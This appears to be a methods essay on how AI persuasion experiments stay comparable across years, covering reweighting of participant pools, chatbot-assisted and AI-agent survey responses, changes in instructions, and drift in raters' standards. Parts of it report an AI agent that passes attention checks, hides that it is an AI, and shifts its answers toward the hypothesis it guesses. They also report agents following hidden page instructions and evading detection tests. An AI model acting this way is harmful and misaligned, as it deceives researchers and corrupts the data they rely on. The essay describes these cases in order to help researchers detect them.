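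AI persuasion research now uses these pools on a very large scale. The preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues reports 76,977 participants across three experiments, all in Britain, and the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) also reports nearly 77,000. An online summary of the work, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, gives 42,357 participants instead. Both figures could be right if the larger is the number of responses and the smaller is the number of people, who would then have given 1.8 responses each on average. The preprint does report separate results for a first and a second chat, and its more than 91,000 conversations would average just over two for each of 42,357 people.

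If 42,357 is the number of individuals, it equals 79% of the active British pool of July 2026, but this doesn't mean that 79% of British Prolific workers have been in the study. The study ended before its results appeared in 2025, so by the time of the pool count some participants will have left and people who never saw the study will have joined. A total built up over weeks can also exceed the number of people present at any one time. If a platform admits people specially for a study, the study's size is an even poorer guide to the usual pool. Calculating a true participation rate would require a list of the people invited and a record of which of them took part.

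Anyone running a persuasion study in Britain today should expect that some participants have already been paid to argue about politics with a chatbot. The first step is to find out how many. Later experiments bear on whether this experience makes them harder to persuade.

A laboratory's files cover only its own studies, so it could ask participants for records of the other studies they have taken part in. Sehgal and colleagues invited 767 Prolific workers to upload their submission history, which lists each study's title and publisher, and 425 did. Such files would reveal many of the participants' earlier AI experiments, although titles can be vague and people who refuse may differ from those who agree.

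It is usually better to keep the entry rule constant, record each person's experience and report the effect separately for newcomers and veterans than to exclude everyone with experience. Exclusion gets harder as more people take part in AI studies, and those still eligible become less typical of the pool.

### Reweighting

Good records allow researchers to correct for composition change. Take an invented model that moves frequent AI users by 6 points and everyone else by 10, each group measured against its own controls. Frequent users make up 20% of the first study. By the second study new people have joined, others have left, and frequent users make up 60%. The average effect changes as follows:

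- Earlier: 0.20 × 6 + 0.80 × 10 = 9.2 points
- Later: 0.60 × 6 + 0.40 × 10 = 7.6 points

The effect has fallen by 1.6 points, although the model is the same and nobody has become harder to persuade.

To undo this, researchers weight each person by their group's share of the desired mix divided by its share of the actual sample. Suppose the later study has 1,000 people. Each of the 600 frequent users gets a weight of 0.20 ÷ 0.60, or one third, and each of the 400 others gets 0.80 ÷ 0.40, or 2. The two groups now count as 200 and 800 people, and the average returns to 9.2.

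Reweighting the earlier sample to match the later mix instead lowers the old model's score from 9.2 to 7.6, which estimates E(old, later). This direction is better for judging a new model. If the new model also scores 7.6 today, the difference between the models is zero.

Weighting reduces precision because some people count six times as much as others. A common approximation for the effective sample size is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. For the later sample, that is 1,000² ÷ 1,667, or 600. The study is therefore as precise as an unweighted one with 600 people, and its margin of error grows by about 29%.

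The method can't correct for a trait that nobody recorded. Suppose the first team asked about age and sex but not AI use, and both samples have the same mix of ages and sexes. Every weight is then 1, so the whole 1.6-point fall remains and could be mistaken for a change in the model. Matching the recorded traits one at a time can also leave combinations of them unmatched, as Peyton and colleagues warn about quota samples. For example, two samples can each be half women and half under 35, even though most of the young people are women in one and men in the other.

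Weighting can't make up for a group that is missing from the earlier study. No weights can make a 2021 sample match one in which 63% of people use ChatGPT every week, because nobody in the 2021 sample used it. False records can also lead to wrong weights. In 2018, a respondent in Venezuela who claimed to live in Ohio would have received an Ohioan's weight.

Weighting also does not remove changes within a group. Suppose frequent users now move by only 4 points instead of 6. The later average is 6.4, and restoring the earlier mix raises it to 8.8, still 0.4 below the original 9.2. If the later test re-ran the old model, the frequent users must be responding differently. If it used a new model, the gap could come from the model or the people, and weighting can't separate the two.

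The least obvious failure happens when people move from one group to another. In the first study, 20% of people were frequent users. If nobody joins or leaves the pool afterwards, but another 40% of it become frequent chatbot users and still move by 10 points, the true average stays at 9.2. The frequent users now include the original ones, who move by 6, and the new ones, who move by 10, so their average is about 8.7. Weighting this group back down to 20% gives an overall effect of 9.7, a false rise of half a point. Researchers could separate the original users from the new ones and avoid this error by asking people when they started using chatbots, as well as how often they use them.

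## Check that people, not chatbots, gave the answers

Researchers can record a participant's age, politics and past studies without knowing whether the participant or a chatbot gave the answers. If a persuasion study finds a smaller effect than it did two years ago, people may have become harder to persuade, or more of them may have let a chatbot fill in the survey. Researchers need evidence about the answers themselves to distinguish these explanations, because re-testing the old model on today's participants would give a lower score in either case.

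### Chatbot help and AI agents

A worker who uses AI assistance still takes part in the study. For example, they might talk to the persuasive model themselves and then ask ChatGPT how to rate the policy. An AI agent, which combines a language model with software that controls a web browser, can complete the whole study without a worker once someone has started it. It can accept the consent form, hold the conversation, move the sliders and submit the answers. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2026) places the two on a continuum, since people can hand over as much of a study as they like.

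When participants use a chatbot to answer a survey, the effect on measured persuasion depends on which answers it supplies. If it only tidies up a comment at the end, the measurement doesn't change. If it supplies the ratings both before and after the conversation, it will probably give similar numbers each time, so that participant adds a shift near zero and lowers the average. Someone who gives their own rating of 40 for a policy before the conversation and copies a chatbot's 70 afterward adds a 30-point shift that persuasion didn't cause. Comparison with the control group removes this false shift only if such copying happens equally often there, which is less likely when the control task is much shorter.

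An agent also reads the persuasive messages, and it may not respond to them as people do. Rilla and colleagues warn that agents may react differently to different experimental conditions because of patterns in their training data. The measured effect shrinks if an agent gives the same ratings whatever it reads, and grows if the agent gives the answers the researcher seems to want.

### One submission in a hundred

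Most estimates of AI assistance rely on what people admit or on software that infers it from their text or typing. Sehgal and colleagues measured it more directly by matching the Prolific records of their 408 weekly ChatGPT users with chat histories those users had donated. Whenever someone had messaged ChatGPT between starting and finishing a study, the researchers used another model to classify whether the exchange showed ChatGPT supplying any part of the response. The lead author checked 100 of these submissions by hand and agreed with the model's classification on 88.

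Researchers found chatbot assistance in 7,100 of the 712,930 submissions, or 1.00%, with an error range of 0.72% to 1.32%. They detected no rise in the rate over more than three years.

Although 68.4% of the workers had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, 5% of them (21 people) made 64% of the assisted submissions. Without those 21, the rate of assisted submissions falls to 0.40%. A study's contamination may therefore depend on whether a few heavy users sign up, and two studies run a week apart could differ for that reason alone.

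Workers may use chatbots for the rating scales in persuasion studies as well as for essay answers. About half of the assisted submissions (52.6%) involved choices, ratings or other answers in a fixed format, and 55.1% involved subjective matters such as attitudes and evaluations. Prolific's optional detector checks only open-ended questions. Approval records don't help much either, because researchers approved 99.6% of assisted submissions and 99.7% of the rest, so a worker can use ChatGPT regularly and keep an excellent record.

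The 1% figure counts only ChatGPT use, which makes it too low because three-quarters of the 408 also used another AI service. But it covers only people who used ChatGPT at least weekly, which probably makes it too high for Prolific as a whole. The researchers also could not see whether people submitted what ChatGPT gave them.

The 408 were also volunteers, from a pool of 2,884 people who qualified for the original study. Only 767 of them donated their chat histories, and just over half of those later shared their Prolific records. Those who wouldn't share their Prolific records used ChatGPT about as much as those who did, which is reassuring, but this comparison leaves out everyone who didn't donate their chat histories. People who had ChatGPT answer hundreds of surveys had an obvious reason to refuse, so the sample may underrepresent them.

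The flat trend needs the same caution, because total assistance could have risen without showing up in these records if workers began cheating with Claude or Gemini instead of ChatGPT. Persuasion studies may also have more AI assistance than average. Assistance was more common in longer and better-paid studies, and a 15-minute conversation with a chatbot takes longer than a short questionnaire. These data come from one platform, so they don't show the rate on any other.

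### Why other estimates are higher

Xu and Malkin got much higher figures from a short survey about drones and privacy in July and August 2025. They recorded what people copied and pasted, and flagged anyone who both copied a passage from the survey and pasted in text from elsewhere, anyone who pasted at least once for each open question, and anyone who admitted using AI. They flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk.

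With about 50 people in each group, those figures represent four and 41 people. The true rate on Prolific could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 19%, and Xu and Malkin flagged only one person in 50 in a longer version of the survey on the same platform. But the gap between the platforms is far too wide to be chance. Two in five of the Mechanical Turk participants also had closely related internet addresses, while nobody on Prolific did, so some of them may have been working together.

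Part of the difference between 1% and 8% comes from what the researchers counted. In Sehgal and colleagues' data, 68.4% of workers had ever used ChatGPT on a study, but they had used it in only 1.00% of submissions. When the researchers directly asked a separate group on Prolific, 11.3% admitted to having ever used AI on a study, and a method that hid individual answers put the figure at 14.2%. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026), 44 of 100 researchers who had collected free-text answers online reported seeing AI-written ones. That is compatible with a very low rate, because if 1% of submissions are AI-assisted, a study of 200 people has about an 87% chance of containing at least one.

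Chatbot use also depends on the task. Lin (2026) notes in *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* that reported use approaches a third in tasks that involve a lot of writing. The average across Sehgal and colleagues' 127,000 studies includes many studies that gave people little reason to use a chatbot.

Different checks for chatbot use can flag mostly different people, even within one study. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2025) reports that 45% of participants in a pilot on Prolific copied or pasted something. The researchers blocked pasting and added other checks for the main study, in which 4.7% tried to copy or paste, 2.7% got a low score from reCAPTCHA, Google's test for automated visitors, and 1.6% followed an instruction in white text that only software should have read.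 Only two of the 16 people who followed the hidden instruction also had a low reCAPTCHA score. Copying or pasting is weak evidence of chatbot use by itself, since 30.7% of the people in Xu and Malkin's survey did so at least once where they could.

A rise from 1% in one paper to 8% in another is therefore not evidence that assistance is increasing. Comparing two persuasion studies requires using the same test for both.

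Blocking copy and paste in the later study but not the earlier one can itself create a difference in results. When Xu and Malkin blocked it on Mechanical Turk, at least 27.5% of participants may still have used AI, and 29.4% gave useless answers, such as "yes" to a question that called for an explanation. Only 67.4% of participants flagged for possible AI use passed a reading check that today's chatbots can easily pass, compared with 90.9% of the others. Xu and Malkin suspect that some used AI for the written answers and clicked through the multiple-choice questions at random. Random ratings would shrink a persuasive effect even if no chatbot had supplied them.

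### The dispute over AI agents

AI agents that answer surveys on their own could do more harm than chatbots that help people answer, because one person can run many agents. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025, PNAS) describes an agent built from OpenAI's o4-mini and given a new invented identity for each trial. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks. It also declined nearly all requests designed to expose AI by asking for things few humans can do, such as reciting the Constitution. Westwood estimated that the agent cost about five cents to complete a survey that might pay $1.50.

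The most worrying result for persuasion research came from an experiment on whether people support military strikes more readily against non-democracies than democracies. In an earlier study of humans, 50% supported striking a non-democracy and 41% supported striking a democracy, a gap of 9 points. Westwood's agent produced 57% and 23%, a gap of 34 points. When asked, it correctly identified the study's purpose in more than 84% of trials. In a second experiment, on welfare, the increase was only about 3 points, so agents don't always exaggerate this much.

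*Reply to Westwood* (Rothschild, Barari and colleagues, 2026) argued that Westwood had shown what an agent could do with a survey link, not that agents were taking part in real studies. To earn money on Prolific, an agent would also have to pass identity checks, build up a believable history and avoid systems that look for odd patterns across many surveys. PNAS rejected the reply. Gordon, one of its five authors, works for Prolific, and Rothschild used to advise the company.

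Their main point is right. Westwood tested the agent outside any panel and, to save time, generated the main sets of answers without the part that imitates human typing and mouse movements. Their complaint that he withheld his code is too broad, because his October 2025 draft links to the code for generating and analysing the answers. He withheld only the scripts that submit them. Westwood argued that even a small number of agents in survey panels could cause meaningful errors, and that existing checks couldn't measure how many there were. He did not claim that agents dominate the panels.

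*AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues, 2026) tested 5,200 respondents from 10 platforms for signs of AI agents and found them in 11–16% of responses on Mechanical Turk and at most 1% on any other platform. Even the flagged responses looked more like the work of older scripted bots than of AI agents. Differences in quality between human respondents on different platforms mattered several times more than agents or AI assistance.

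Prolific paid for the study and supplied the detector. In Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, Westwood objected to the company's financial stake and pointed out that outsiders could not test the detector. Gordon replied that in trials the detector had caught all 125 surveys completed by AI and cleared all 124 completed by humans. The 125 AI surveys came from only five systems, so the result is weak evidence about other kinds of agents.

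Zhang, Walatka and colleagues provided independent evidence in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (PNAS, October 2026). They first gave a survey to 211 people in person to find out which tests people fail. They kept five tests that commercial AI agents failed but people rarely failed, then flagged every online respondent who failed at least one.

| Source of participants | Number tested | Failed at least one test |
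|---|---|---|
| In person | 211 | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 200 | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 105 | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 76 | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 105 | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics panel | 102 | 19.6% |
| Mechanical Turk, through CloudResearch | 100 | 41.0% |

Prolific's rate was not statistically different from the in-person rate. These results support Gordon and colleagues on which platforms are best and worst, but the rates for the platforms in between are far above 1%. Those rates may be high because humans who paste text or look up an answer can also fail the tests. The 41% on Mechanical Turk is likewise the share of participants who failed a test, not the share who were agents.

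Westwood's worry about undetected agents remains. A specialist who had full access to the survey and could practise on it built an agent that the tests never caught. The agent took 22.5 minutes and cost $6.23 to complete a survey that paid $1, so Zhang and colleagues reasonably conclude that nobody would run it for profit. The tests also missed a third of the cases in which people helped ChatGPT Atlas, a commercial agent, through the survey, although a flaw in the survey may have contributed.

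Cost is becoming a weaker defence against chatbots answering surveys. In *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026) tested nine agents in January and February, including three that anyone can download and run on their own computer. Those three had no usage fees, though they needed electricity and a powerful machine, while the commercial agents cost about 5 cents to $1.81 per survey. The free agents were competitive at completing the survey, but every agent tested failed at least one check. All three free agents followed an instruction hidden on the page where humans could not see it, and their written answers differed most from those of 3,242 people on Prolific.

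Nobody has yet shown an agent that is both cheap and able to reliably avoid detection on a real platform. But the free agents ran on small models already available in January 2026, and a 2026 estimate of prevalence may be badly out of date by the next study.

Laboratories can keep every participant's written answers and typing records so that, when a better test for chatbot answers appears, they can apply it to the old study as well as the new one. They can then report each study's effect with and without the people the test flags. They should preferably flag people based on answers given before the conversation, because a test of later answers may remove different kinds of people from the persuaded group and the control group, which would undo the random assignment.

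### How much contamination a trend needs

Let c be the share of participants whose ratings come from a chatbot, E the persuasive effect among everyone else, and A the effect that appears in the chatbot's ratings. The study then measures:

(1 − c) × E + c × A

If the chatbot's ratings show no effect, A is zero and the result is (1 − c) times its proper size. When c is 10%, an effect of 0.40 standard deviations becomes 0.36. Sehgal and colleagues cite these figures from a simulation in *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* (Asher, Gold and colleagues, 2026). When c is 1%, the effect becomes 0.396, a loss too small to detect in an ordinary study.

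Suppose a study measured an effect of 10 points when 1% of its participants were contaminated in this way. The table shows what share would later have to be contaminated to produce a smaller measured effect, if neither the model nor the people had changed.

| Effect in the later study | Contaminated share needed |
|---|---|
| 9.5 points | 6% |
| 9 points | 11% |
| 7 points | 31% |
| 5 points | 50% |

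If contaminated answers still show part of the effect, even more of them are needed to explain a given drop. In 2018, Mechanical Turk respondents with disguised connections reacted about 28% as strongly as everyone else. If contaminated answers showed the effect at that strength, about 42% of all answers would have to be contaminated for the measured effect to fall from 10 points to 7.

Nothing published about Prolific suggests a rise of that size, so AI assistance is a poor explanation for a large fall between two studies there. Changing platforms, however, could noticeably affect the results. If everyone who failed Zhang and colleagues' tests had given ratings that showed no effect, a true effect of 10 points would have been measured as 5.9 on Mechanical Turk and 9.4 on Prolific. A laboratory that moved from Mechanical Turk to Prolific would then have measured a 3.5-point increase in persuasion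 from an unchanged model, as large as the gap between the two GPT-4o releases that Hackenburg and colleagues compared. This is a worst case, because some of the flagged people will have given genuine ratings.

Chatbot answers can also shift simple averages, which have no control group to help offset the error. Zhang and colleagues asked people how ethical it was to use AI to complete surveys. The average on Mechanical Turk was 1.47 points higher than among people tested in person, but only 0.37 points higher after the researchers removed the flagged answers. People who use AI on surveys presumably find it more acceptable, so this question was more prone to the problem than most. Ratings of a chatbot's helpfulness or honesty could be affected in the same way.

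Contamination can also inflate an effect, and fewer people need to use chatbots for that to happen. Sehgal and colleagues cite a projection by Westwood and Frederick in which assistance in 4.4% of responses inflates a result by 2.3 percentage points. This implies that the assisted answers differ from the rest by about 52 points (2.3 ÷ 0.044). Adding 3 points to a persuasive effect would then take a rise in contamination of about 6 percentage points, or about 12 if the gap were roughly 25 points, as it was between Westwood's agent and real people in the military experiment.

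If the true effect is 10 points, chatbot ratings that show no effect fall short of it by only 10 points, while chatbot ratings that follow the researcher's hypothesis can overshoot it by much more. An unexplained rise in persuasiveness therefore deserves a closer check for chatbots than an equally large fall. But if chatbots produce about 1% of the ratings in each group, they can shift an effect measured on a scale from 0 to 100 by only about one point, even if all their ratings are at one end of the scale.

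## Keep the instructions and the raters' standards constant

Two studies can recruit the same kind of people, all answering for themselves, and still get different results because only one consent form mentioned AI.

### What participants know about their partner

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had participants answer ten quiz questions while a partner, either a human or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, argued for the right or wrong answer. They told participants that the partner could be "another human participant or an AI" and that its input "may or may not be helpful".

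In their 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues didn't tell participants whether their partner was an AI. They also didn't ask them to guess, because most took part in several conversations and the question could have affected the later ones. Participants in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) learned their partner's identity only at the debriefing. But in 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues told participants in the consent form that the study might involve a conversation with an AI model. They therefore tested GPT-4o under different instructions in their two papers, which could affect a comparison of the results.

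The wording of instructions can change how closely people pay attention. People who are told that advice may be unhelpful have a reason to check it, and will probably follow fewer wrong answers. *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026) told people that it was collecting diverse opinions to train AI, which might have encouraged them to write fuller arguments than they would in an ordinary chat.

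That story was also meant to stop people from guessing the study's aim and giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. This danger may be small. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) cites a 2019 test by Mummolo and Peterson with over 12,000 participants, in which telling people the hypothesis did not change the effects, though that test came before today's chatbots.

Hackenburg and colleagues also argue that people who were only trying to please researchers would not have kept their new opinions for months. When they contacted people again five to ten months after the conversation, 1.9 points of the AI's original 12.9-point effect remained. This argument is convincing for the 1.9 points that lasted. Some of the 11 points that faded could still have been politeness, although the effects of real persuasion fade too.

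Instructions can also lower trust, and so can believing that a partner is AI. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* compared people who were warned with people who weren't, and one of its studies added a third group that also read about the model's specific motives. If a warning helps people resist, as the paper's title states, then an ethics board that required one in every consent form would make later models look less persuasive.

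A laboratory that has to change the wording of its instructions can randomly give half of its new participants the old version. Only that half should be compared with the earlier study. The difference between the two halves' results shows how much the new wording matters.

### Pay, time limits and chat rules

Liu and colleagues paid quiz takers for correct answers and paid human persuaders when quiz takers chose the answer the persuader had argued for. A bonus for being right encourages people to check what they hear, which should help honest persuaders and hurt dishonest ones. Hackenburg and colleagues asked about political opinions, which have no correct answer to reward.

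The result also depends on how often persuaders must argue for wrong answers. Quiz takers followed Claude more often than they followed human persuaders, by 3.5 percentage points when the persuader argued for the right answer and by 10.3 when it argued for the wrong one. A later study that used only wrong answers would report a larger lead for AI even if neither the model nor the people had changed.

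Bonuses for human persuaders can narrow AI's lead. In the 2026 experiments, randomly chosen Prolific workers earned £12 an hour, plus £10 if they finished in the top tenth, and moved people by 4.7 points. Workers who had done well in a persuasion tournament earned £24 an hour, competed for prizes of up to £1,000 and moved people by 7.2 points. They had also been selected for skill and had practised in the tournament, so the money may explain only part of the difference.

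Studies also set different limits on conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues let people leave after two exchanges, while the study of AI warnings required at least three. Chen and colleagues kept people on the page for at least 30 seconds and ended chatbot conversations after 500 seconds. But a time limit doesn't keep the amount of persuasion constant, because a faster model can fit more text into 500 seconds.

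In one of the 2026 experiments, the AI normally wrote 294 words per reply and answered in under a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to about 55 words and made it wait 92 seconds on average, its effect fell by 4.2 points. That drop is larger than the 3.5-point gap between the two GPT-4o releases, so a slower chat window with shorter replies could hide an improvement of that size. The researchers changed speed and length together, so the result doesn't show which mattered more.

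The number of rounds also affects the measured lead. On the first quiz question, people followed Claude about 13 percentage points more often than they followed human persuaders, but this lead shrank by about a point with each further question. It would have averaged about 12 points over three questions, compared with 7.6 over all ten.

Liu and colleagues also told participants that using web search or AI tools would get them excluded. This rule discourages AI assistance, but it also stops honest participants from checking doubtful claims, which may make every persuader look more effective. Disabling copy and paste mostly affects human persuaders. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that it may have slowed their human persuaders compared with settings where people can paste prepared answers.

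Live studies also need a rule for people who can't find a partner. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, anyone who had waited three minutes for a human partner got an AI instead, and 66 of the 141 people in the AI group had been switched this way. They may have joined when few others were online. A busier study would switch fewer people, so its AI group could have a different mix. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the longer wait for human partners did not alter AI's advantage in their own study.

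### When an AI model does the screening

GPT-4 graded the effort check in the 2026 experiments, but developers retire old models, so a later team may have to use a different grader. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 recruits are attentive and would move by 10 points, while 200 are careless and would move by 2. The measured effect would be 10 points if the grader rejected every careless recruit and 8.4 if it accepted everyone, even though the persuasive model, the pool and the screening task were the same.

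As with tests for chatbot answers, a later team can apply its new grader to stored screening answers, drop anyone it rejects and recalculate the old effect. This works only if the new grader is stricter. A more lenient grader would have admitted people the original study turned away. They never had the conversation, so nobody can know how much it would have changed their views.

The control conversation can also depend on an AI model. If a replacement for GPT-4o included political opinions in its small talk, the control group's views might shift, which would change the measured effect.

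Researchers also exclude people after the conversation. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* dropped 47 unfinished trials and another 182 in which the participant had not initially chosen the best option under the rules of the game, leaving 184 of 413. A later study that kept such trials would measure persuasion in a different group.

### Hidden repeats

Raters' standards can change even when their instructions don't. After reading hundreds of chatbot answers, a rater may come to dislike a phrase that seemed harmless on the first day. To check for this, researchers can use hidden repeats, showing a rater the same item again, unannounced, to see whether the label changes.

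Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026), in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, used hidden repeats in a study of the phrase "rather than", which recent AI models use heavily in academic writing. Two of the researchers (A1 and A2) labelled 1,000 uses from papers published in 2019 and 2026 as annoying, legitimate, unsure or unreadable, without knowing which paper each use came from. They worked in two batches of 500 on different days, and in each batch 40 early items reappeared later.

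| | A1 | A2 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats that kept their label | 61 of 80 (76%) | 67 of 80 (84%) |
| Repeats that changed to "annoying" | 3 | 2 |
| Repeats that changed from "annoying" | 4 | 0 |
| "Annoying" rate for 2026 papers, first batch | 11.5% | 5.6% |
| "Annoying" rate for 2026 papers, second batch | 11.6% | 10.0% |

The direction of the changes matters more than their number. A1 was less consistent than A2 but changed about as many labels to "annoying" as away from it, which suggests inconsistency without drift. A2 made only two changes, which is too few to show a direction.

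But A2's "annoying" rate nearly doubled between the batches. The hidden repeats couldn't detect this because each one appeared in the same batch as its original, and A2's rate was flat within each batch. Both batches sampled the same collections of 2026 papers, so a change in the writing probably doesn't explain the rise. Chance still could, since a test for a rise across A2's whole labelling order fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07).

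If the first batch had contained an old model's answers and the second a new model's, A2's labels would have made the new model look almost twice as annoying.

To detect such a jump, researchers would have to repeat items from the first batch in the second, probably several hundred of them. In 40 random items, a rate of 5.6% produces about two "annoying" labels and a rate of 10.0% produces four, a difference too small to interpret. Repeating only the items that annoyed someone the first time would be misleading, because those labels can only change from "annoying" to "not annoying", so ordinary inconsistency would look like growing tolerance.

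### What random order protects

Zamaraeva and colleagues shuffled the items, so uses from 2019 and 2026 were spread throughout each batch. If a rater got stricter halfway through, the change would affect both groups and so wouldn't create a false difference between them.

Putting the answers in random order doesn't keep the overall flagging rate constant or make separate sessions comparable. Even the measured size of a real difference may change. Suppose a rater flags 5% of an old model's answers and 10% of a new model's, then starts flagging both twice as often. The gap grows from 5 percentage points to 10.

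A rater can also start objecting to different things while their overall rate stays constant. A1's rate for 2026 papers barely changed between the two batches, but the share of uses that annoyed A1 that were in sentences with "we" as the subject rose from 17% to 41%. A1 labelled the second batch after the team had analysed the first. Among legitimate uses, the share stayed at 12–13%. The researchers tested hundreds of such patterns, so this one may be partly luck.

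The two raters' standards also diverged. In a later session with new items, A1 marked a higher share of uses from 2026 papers as annoying than before (17.9%), and A2 marked a lower share (5.0%). Averaging the two rates would have hidden most of this change.

Replacing a rater can cause a much larger change. On 50 items that everyone could read, a fifth researcher marked 35 as annoying, while A1 marked four and A2 marked one. The instructions asked people to go with their reaction, which leaves a lot of room for personal taste.

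### Why noise is not drift

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, studied repeated judgments in PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for chatbot answers. They found 683 pairs in which the same person had scored two nearly identical exchanges. In 136 of those pairs (20%), the scores differed by at least 15 points. In 44 of the 136, the prompt, the answer and the model were identical.

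The researchers judged that 25 of these 44 inconsistencies (57%) came from people who had no real preference. For example, one person scored the same polite reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers attributed another 14 (32%) to opinions formed on the spot and four (9%) to confusion or careless reading. Only one case (2%) seemed to involve a real preference, which they described as unsettled rather than changed.

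These figures don't show that changed preferences are rare, because the researchers had no category for a lasting change of mind. They also acknowledge that other people might classify some cases differently. They looked only at inconsistent scores, so the 57% is not a share of all repeated judgments.

The "Hello" scores show why a large inconsistency isn't necessarily drift. If a rater's scores vary at random by the same amount each year, their average over thousands of answers stays about the same, whereas drift would change it.

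A change in the amount of noise can still cause a false trend. Suppose raters who have a preference choose a new model's answer 70% of the time, and one choice in five is a coin flip. The win rate is 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 50, or 66%. If two choices in five later become coin flips, it falls to 62%, although nobody's taste has changed. Hidden repeats would reveal this because raters would make the same choice twice less often.

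Removing inconsistent raters can create a false trend too. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rated how harmful prompts were, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the more consistent half of raters gave scores 13.2 points higher on average than the other half. If both halves had contributed equally, a laboratory that began dropping the less consistent half would see its average harm score rise by 6.6 points on the same prompts.

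### What to publish

Zamaraeva and colleagues printed the full text of their annotation pages, so another team can give new raters the same instructions. They did not record which dated version of each OpenAI model they used, so nobody can be sure of using the same models again. Hackenburg and colleagues released their analysis code but withheld most transcripts, which often contain personal data and could help someone train a persuasive model.

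To repeat a study, a later team needs:

- the consent form, instructions, warnings and debriefing, word for word
- what participants knew about their partner at each stage, and any question asking them to guess
- pay and bonuses for participants and human persuaders, with the conditions for earning them
- the minimum and maximum number of exchanges, all time limits, and the speed and length of replies
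- the matching rule, the longest wait, and how many people switched groups
- rules on pasting, web search and AI tools, including any penalty
- the screening task, the pass mark, the grader's instructions and dated version, and how many people failed
- the topic, instructions and dated model version for the control conversation
- every later exclusion, with its reason and the number of people or trials removed
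- the raters' instructions, examples and answer options
- the date and mix of items in each batch, how the order was set, and each rater's results on hidden repeats

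## Measure familiarity with AI text and suspicion of it

A laboratory can use the same consent form for years while its participants grow more familiar with AI and some come to believe they can spot AI writing at a glance.

Skill is how well a person tells AI text from human text. Readiness to suspect is how often they call a text AI, whoever wrote it. A reader who calls everything AI will identify all the AI text but mislabel all the human text. Neither measure shows how suspicion affects a study's results, because people can be sure a message came from an AI and still find it convincing.

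### Who can recognise AI text

Some people are very good at recognizing AI text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, paid nine freelancers to read nonfiction articles of under 1,000 words and decide whether a human or an AI had written each one. Half the articles came from American publications, and a model wrote the other half to match the same titles and subtitles. In the first batch of 60, the five freelancers who often used chatbots for writing identified 92.7% of GPT-4o's articles and mistook 3.3% of the human ones for AI. The other four, who never used chatbots or used them only for other tasks, identified 56.7% and mistook about 52%, which is close to guessing. Yet they rated their confidence at 4.0 out of 5 on average, not far below the frequent users' 4.4.

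Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025), in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, found no sign that frequent AI users are better at telling AI text from human text. They showed 254 Czech speakers 17 pairs of passages of about 100 words and asked which passage in each pair a human had written. GPT-4o had produced the other by continuing a human text. One randomly chosen group was told after each pair whether they had been right. That group answered 65.1% correctly, compared with 55.4% in the group without feedback. How often people used AI did not predict success in either group (p = 0.40 with feedback and 0.78 without).

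The studies counted different things as experience. Milička and colleagues asked how often people worked with AI for any purpose, while Russell and colleagues were interested in writing. Someone who asked a chatbot for recipes every day would have counted as a frequent user in the first study but as a non-expert in the second.

Russell and colleagues began with five people, noticed that one was nearly perfect, and recruited four more with similar backgrounds. All four did well, which is evidence that the background helps. But nine people chosen this way can't show how well frequent users do in general.

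The Czech task was also harder in some ways, because a 100-word passage contains fewer clues than a full article and a model that continues someone else's text has a style to copy. The Czech result is imprecise too. In the feedback group, the margin of error is wide enough that the odds of a right answer could be more than three times as high at one end of the eight-point AI-use scale as at the other.

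Perhaps people learn to recognize AI text by reading it side by side with human text while knowing which is which. People who edit chatbot drafts for a living get that kind of practice, and so did the Czech feedback group, whose odds of being right rose by about 5% with each further pair. Without feedback, people can keep using a bad rule indefinitely. The Czech participants tended to assume that a human had written the more readable passage, and those without feedback were least accurate, scoring below chance, when they felt most certain.

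Neither confidence nor general AI use is therefore a good stand-in for skill in a persuasion study. It is better to ask how often people use AI to write or edit text, separately from how often they use it at all.

How well people detect AI text also depends on which model wrote it. One of Russell and colleagues' experts caught between 87% and 100% of the articles by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only 16.7% of those by o1-pro, a newer OpenAI model. When the researchers instructed o1-pro to sound more human, this expert caught none. The five experts' average fell from 92.7% on the first batch to 79.3% on plain o1-pro articles and 74.0% on the humanised ones, although their majority vote remained almost perfect. Another expert, who had never used Claude, mistook 30% of the human-written articles in the Claude batch for AI text.

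Better prompts can also make AI text harder to recognise, without a new model. In *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2025), 19 language-technology researchers and students judged texts in nine languages. Their average accuracy was 87.6%, ranging from about 50% on Arabic tweets and Vietnamese Wikipedia articles to 100% on some news. The annotators then wrote new prompts that asked for more detail and less formulaic structure, and their accuracy fell to 72.5%. If people in a later study recognise fewer AI messages, they may be as skilled as before but reading harder texts.

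### Accusations against books that predate ChatGPT

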